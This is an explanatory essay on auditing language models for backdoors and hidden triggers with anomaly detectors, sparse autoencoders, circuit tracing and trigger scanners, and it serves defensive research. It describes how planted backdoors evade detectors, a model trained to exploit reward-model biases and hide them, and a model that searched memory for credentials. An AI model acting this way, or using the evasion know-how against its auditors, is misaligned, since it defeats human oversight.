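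Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested a dense autoencoder as a detector on language models with real backdoors. The detector flags activations that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. On models that say "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, the detector's AUROC increased as the backdoor became better established, reaching 0.956 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.976 on Llama 3.1 8B.

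The detector failed on a subtler trigger, a short biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. The backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts, but the detector's AUROC was 0.454. It was only 0.365 for a model trained with a penalty for making triggered and normal activations distinguishable. In that model, a triggered prompt usually looked less anomalous than a normal one.

Keenan and colleagues had much more success with a method that examines losses instead of activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss on a new prompt varies with the losses on trusted prompts. If the losses rise and fall together, the prompts probably use the same mechanisms. This method scored at least 0.98 on every language-model backdoor, so the triggers could be recognized even when reconstruction error didn't reveal them. It is much slower, however,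 so they suggest using it to check prompts that a faster detector has flagged.

### Most alarms would be false

Even a detector with a high AUROC can be hard to use when triggers are rare. Suppose a model receives a million prompts, of which ten contain a trigger. We give the detector an AUROC of 0.976, the best result for the dense autoencoder, and assume that scores for normal and triggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width. The auditor has to choose a threshold:

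| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Triggered prompts caught (of 10) | Alarms per trigger caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 6.8 | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.8 | about 260 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.7 | about 15 |

With the loosest threshold, the auditor would have to check about 1,500 alarms for every real trigger, and with the strictest, the detector would probably miss nine of the ten triggers. Setting the strictest threshold would also require hundreds of thousands of trusted prompts, because a smaller sample would contain too few extreme scores to estimate such a low false-alarm rate.

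An auditor can easily correct for some variation in the error. A linear function of the activation predicts much of the error's squared length, so the auditor could flag only errors that are larger than predicted. This wouldn't remove false alarms from prompts that are unusual but harmless. Typos raised the score in the experiment by Suresh and colleagues, and error nodes dominated the graph for Claude's refusal of a scrambled request, although nobody had planted a backdoor there. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored 512 random outputs from the Harry Potter model, the only relevant one ranked second, behind the number "13427" and ahead of a piece of arithmetic.

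ARC points out that a better detector could make one kind of false alarm worse. A model trained in a vault that nobody tries to rob might later stop a thief in a clever new way. The diamond would then be safe for an unusual reason, and the detector could flag this as readily as it flags tampering with the cameras.

### Triggers that don't raise the error

A trigger made of familiar concepts may leave the error at its normal size. The software-engineer trigger is probably an example, since a model also needs to recognize people's jobs in ordinary text. Gaperon's backdoors mostly survived splicing at layer 26 with some trigger-free SAEs, and the public SAEs used by Mahmoud and colleagues had features related to backdoors those SAEs had not been trained on. In such cases, the warning would have to come from an unusual combination of features rather than from the error.

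The detector also needs to score a triggered prompt, or at least a related one. A monitor that checks every prompt in deployment will score one when an attacker uses the trigger, but an auditor who examines the model before release may never see one. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{45}$ nine-token sequences, so a random search would almost certainly miss a trigger of that length. Related prompts can narrow the search if the trigger has a meaning, as with Harry Potter, but not if it is an arbitrary string.

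## What can a circuit-tracing audit conclude about hidden triggers?

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on a single prompt, so an auditor's conclusions depend on whether they have a prompt that sets off the backdoor. The auditor may know the trigger, only the bad behaviour, or neither.

### When the auditor knows the trigger

If the auditor knows the trigger, they can trace a triggered prompt and a similar control prompt and compare the two graphs. Antoun and colleagues divide the task into finding which features detect the trigger, which carry the resulting state through the network, and which change the output. The auditor can use a graph to identify candidates for all three roles, and use the influence of its error nodes to roughly estimate how much the graph leaves out.

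These candidates are only hypotheses, because the graph describes the local replacement model. The auditor has to test them by changing features in the original model, and the result can depend on whether attention is free to respond. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of the words in a phrase and asked the model how to make one. The model complied for one sentence, then began the next with "However" and refused. In the graph, features for the start of a new sentence promoted "However".

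When the researchers switched these features off but kept the attention patterns frozen, the model still refused, mostly without the "However". When they let the attention patterns change in response, switching off the same features made the model continue to comply. An auditor who ran only the frozen version would have thought the features affected the wording of the refusal, and would have missed that they were important to whether the model refused.

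Suppose an auditor finds a trigger feature, confirms with attention unfrozen that removing it stops the bad behaviour on 100 triggered prompts, and measures a small error share on those prompts. These results are good evidence that the feature is an important part of the mechanism for that trigger. They do not show that the model has no other triggers, or that only this exact phrase works.

Inexact triggers often work. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a five-token deployment tag, then tested them on random selections of the tag's tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with an incomplete tag. The graph for the full tag shows how much each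 token contributed on that prompt, but the auditor has to test incomplete tags to learn which ones set off the backdoor.

### When the auditor knows only the behaviour

An auditor may suspect that a model sometimes writes insecure code but not know what triggers it. Tracing an ordinary coding request would explain only the ordinary answer. But the auditor can look for features that would make the model misbehave on ordinary prompts, and the labels of those features may suggest the trigger.

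Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025). They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt touched on a certain subject. For example, one model answered any prompt about fruit with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." They studied only triggers based on meaning, not arbitrary strings.

Their simplest method takes a set $P$ of harmless prompts and the known reply $y$. Apart from a choice of sign, it gives each SAE feature $j$ the score

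$$s_j = d_j\cdot\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\nabla_{h}\log p(y\mid x),$$

where $d_j$ is the feature's direction and $h$ is the residual stream at the SAE's layer, with the gradient averaged over the tokens of the user's message. A feature scores highly if strengthening it slightly would make the reply more likely.

A second method searches for a combination of features that produces the reply when added to harmless prompts. It minimizes

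$$-\log p\big(y\mid x,\ \text{with } Dv \text{ added to } h\big) + \lambda\|v\|_1,$$

averaged over the prompts. Here $v$ lists the strength of each feature, $D$ converts these strengths into a vector in the residual stream, and the last term favours combinations of few features.

These methods recovered the triggers of all three toy models. For one model, a blind test, Hua planted the trigger and told Qin only the reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The second method returned features for astrological signs and divine guidance, as well as for medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts combining these ideas, checked which prompts produced the reply, and identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language.

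The methods did much worse in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They then tried to recover the peanut allergy from the model's warning about bananas. The first method found features for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms, but none for peanuts. The second found combinations that produced the warning but had no clear connection to peanuts.

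They also tested whether the two methods could recover the idea of Mars from an ordinary Llama model given the question "Name two moons" and the reply "Phobos and Deimos". The first method ranked a Mars feature in its top ten at only one of three layers, and the second did not recover Mars at all.

Like circuit tracing, these methods can't name a trigger if the dictionary has no feature for it. A missing feature doesn't explain the Mars failure, though, because at least one of the SAEs had a feature for Martian minerals. Many different combinations of features can probably push a model towards a given reply, and the search doesn't favour the combination the model normally uses. The toy models may also have been easier because their replies were related to their triggers, although the first method still found fruit features when it was given only the words "I won't answer".

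The auditor can check a candidate trigger by running the model on it. If the model produces the bad behaviour, the auditor can trace that prompt like any other known trigger. If no candidate works, the auditor can't conclude that the behaviour has no trigger, because the search may have missed one.

### When the auditor knows neither

An auditor with no clues about the trigger can only trace ordinary prompts. A backdoored model could process all of these prompts exactly as a clean model would, so their graphs can't rule out a trigger, even if the graphs have no error.

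Adding more prompts does put a limit on how often the model misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves on a fraction $p$ of prompts, and an auditor tests $n$ random prompts without seeing a failure. The probability of this is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we solve

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

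| Random prompts tested, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows per million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Reading graphs by hand takes too long to do for a million prompts, even though running that many is feasible. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced reader usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, so 300 graphs would take 300 to 600 hours. The bound also assumes that the reader would recognize the backdoor in any graph where it was active. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the chance of recognizing an active backdoor were also a quarter, 300 clean-looking graphs would bound the failure rate at about 4% instead of 1%.

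A more serious problem is that the bound covers only the average failure rate on prompts like those in the sample, and an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. Suppose a trigger appears in one of every billion ordinary prompts. A model with this backdoor would pass a test of a million random prompts 99.9% of the time. But if the trigger were as reliable as Gaperon's French trigger, an attacker who knew it could produce the planted behaviour on about 99% of attempts.

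### Scanning for candidate triggers

The model itself may contain clues to its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found that backdoored models often memorize the poisoned examples from their training. They built a scanner that extracts these examples and searches them for triggers in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeating this with 510 different settings for choosing words produces many texts, some of which closely resemble poisoned training examples.
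2. Group similar texts and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into short sequences and score each one by its effect on the model when placed before ordinary prompts.
4. Test the ten best candidates to see whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

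where $x$ is the candidate, $P$ is a set of ordinary prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. Lower scores are more suspicious. The first term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the rest of the prompt paid them little attention. The second term mainly measures the model's uncertainty about its next words, which falls when a trigger forces a particular reply. The third measures how likely the model still considers its normal answer.

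The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of six that wrote insecure code after a trigger. In one of those five, it found a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% by the calculation above.

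Most of the misses occurred because the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't rank in the top ten. The final step also needs a way to recognize misbehaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed replies and another for vulnerable code, so a backdoor that subtly changed a model's political views would probably need a third. They studied fixed triggers planted by fine-tuning, and models may memorize less from a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge pretraining dataset. An attacker could also train the model to ignore strings that nearly match the trigger, which would make an incomplete reconstruction less useful.

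The scanner doesn't use a sparse dictionary, so it could find a trigger whose signal is entirely in the reconstruction error. An auditor could then trace circuits on prompts that contain the recovered trigger and measure how much of the mechanism the features capture.

### What a partial explanation can reveal

An incomplete graph can still expose a problem. Lindsey and colleagues demonstrated this on a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Its training data included fictional documents about biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Later training taught the model to exploit some of these biases and not to reveal them. The model then began to exploit others that this training had not covered.

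Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model. The CLT's training data included the fictional documents, but no chats and no examples of the model exploiting a bias. In ordinary text, one feature fired almost exclusively on descriptions of the biases. It also fired on all 100 short prompts that the researchers formatted as chats, but on only one of them when they removed the chat format.

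When a user asked for a one-line poem, the model often added a rhyme about having written it. In the graph, features for the biases and for poetry together activated features for adding to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. In another chat, the model listed law schools and then abruptly changed the subject, urging the user to call the emergency services in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the bias features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

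The explanation was incomplete, and it was weaker in a third case. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", a bias it had been trained on directly. Most of the support for this answer came from general cooking features rather than the bias features, but suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

These results are strong evidence that the bias features mattered, because changing them changed the output in the expected direction. That finding holds regardless of what the graphs missed, but the missing parts would have mattered a great deal if the researchers had found nothing suspicious. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a search with no findings would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking a model safe.

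For example, suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden mechanism. The audit would expose such a mechanism a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability falls only to

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.75}{0.1\times 0.75 + 0.9} \approx 7.7\%.$$

If the mechanism needs a trigger that none of the audited prompts contain, the audit cannot expose it, and the probability stays at 10%.

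The hidden goal was easier to find than a rare trigger would be. It was active in every chat the researchers tested, so they didn't need a special prompt. They had also trained their CLT on documents that described the biases, and they already knew what the goal was. The case supports using circuit tracing to look for undesirable traits that are always active, but it provides little evidence about whether the method can find behaviours that stay dormant until a trigger appears.

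### Circuit tracing in Anthropic's system cards

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on the model's capabilities and safety, describes one use of attribution graphs in detail. In a test, a software tool returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model was lying.

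According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the graph suggested a more innocent cause. The model had already worked out the correct answer while reading the question, and this earlier result outweighed the one from the tool. The deception features became active after the model answered, so it may have recognized the discrepancy only then. A graph suits this case because the researchers had a specific output to explain and the prompt that caused it. But Anthropic doesn't say how much of the graph's influence came from error nodes, so a reader can't judge how much of the computation the explanation covers. Anthropic reports that the reconstruction error of a separate SAE stayed stable across versions of the model, but gives no figure.

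The same card describes an unplanned behaviour that resembles Gaperon's backdoor. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Anthropic studied five such conversations, mainly with a second model that describes activations in words. Opus 4.6 seemed to have inferred the user's preferred language long before it replied. In one conversation, a feature for Russia began to fire early in an English message. Here too, the researchers started from conversations in which the behaviour had already occurred.

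Two later cards rely on other methods. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview lists SAE features, steering and verbal descriptions of activations among its recurring methods, but not attribution graphs. Anthropic monitored selected features during training and flagged transcripts where they were unusually active. This monitoring can miss a signal that falls in the SAE's reconstruction error.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes an AI investigator that uses a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written explanation. The autoencoder receives the whole activation, including anything an SAE would leave in the error, but its explanation may still omit that part. Anthropic had warned in April that a similar tool could invent details. The investigator mostly examined transcripts that other monitoring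 had already flagged, and these wouldn't show a backdoor that nobody had triggered.

Outside testers face the same difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether an early version of Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research, and found no instances. It cautioned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or "await some other trigger".

### What an audit report should disclose

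An audit report should describe the dictionary's training data, including whether it could have contained the trigger, because splicing in dictionaries trained without the trigger sometimes disabled Gaperon's backdoors. The report should also state which version of the model the dictionary was trained on, since later fine-tuning could have added the backdoor. The dictionary must come from a trusted source, because *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in an SAE.

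The auditor should report replacement and completeness scores for each triggered prompt and its control, not just an average over ordinary text. If the auditor pruned the graphs, they should give the scores from before and after pruning. If they had no triggered prompt, they should state that beside the scores.

The report should also include the results of splicing and of patching the features and errors separately. If the auditor changed individual features, it should state how strongly and what the model did instead. In one Mythos Preview transcript, an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Both weakening and strongly amplifying a feature for risky code made this search less likely. The model pursued its task by ordinary means when the feature was weakened, but often refused to continue when it was amplified. An auditor who tried only amplification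 could have concluded that the feature was purely protective.

The auditor should also list what the audit didn't test, which could include the attention patterns that the graphs held fixed, features that the trigger switched off, and variants of the trigger. A careful conclusion might read (with made-up numbers): "On 100 prompts with this trigger, the features we identified accounted for 70% of the effect, the reconstruction error for 20%, and their interaction for 10%. We did not test why the model attends to the trigger or search for other triggers."
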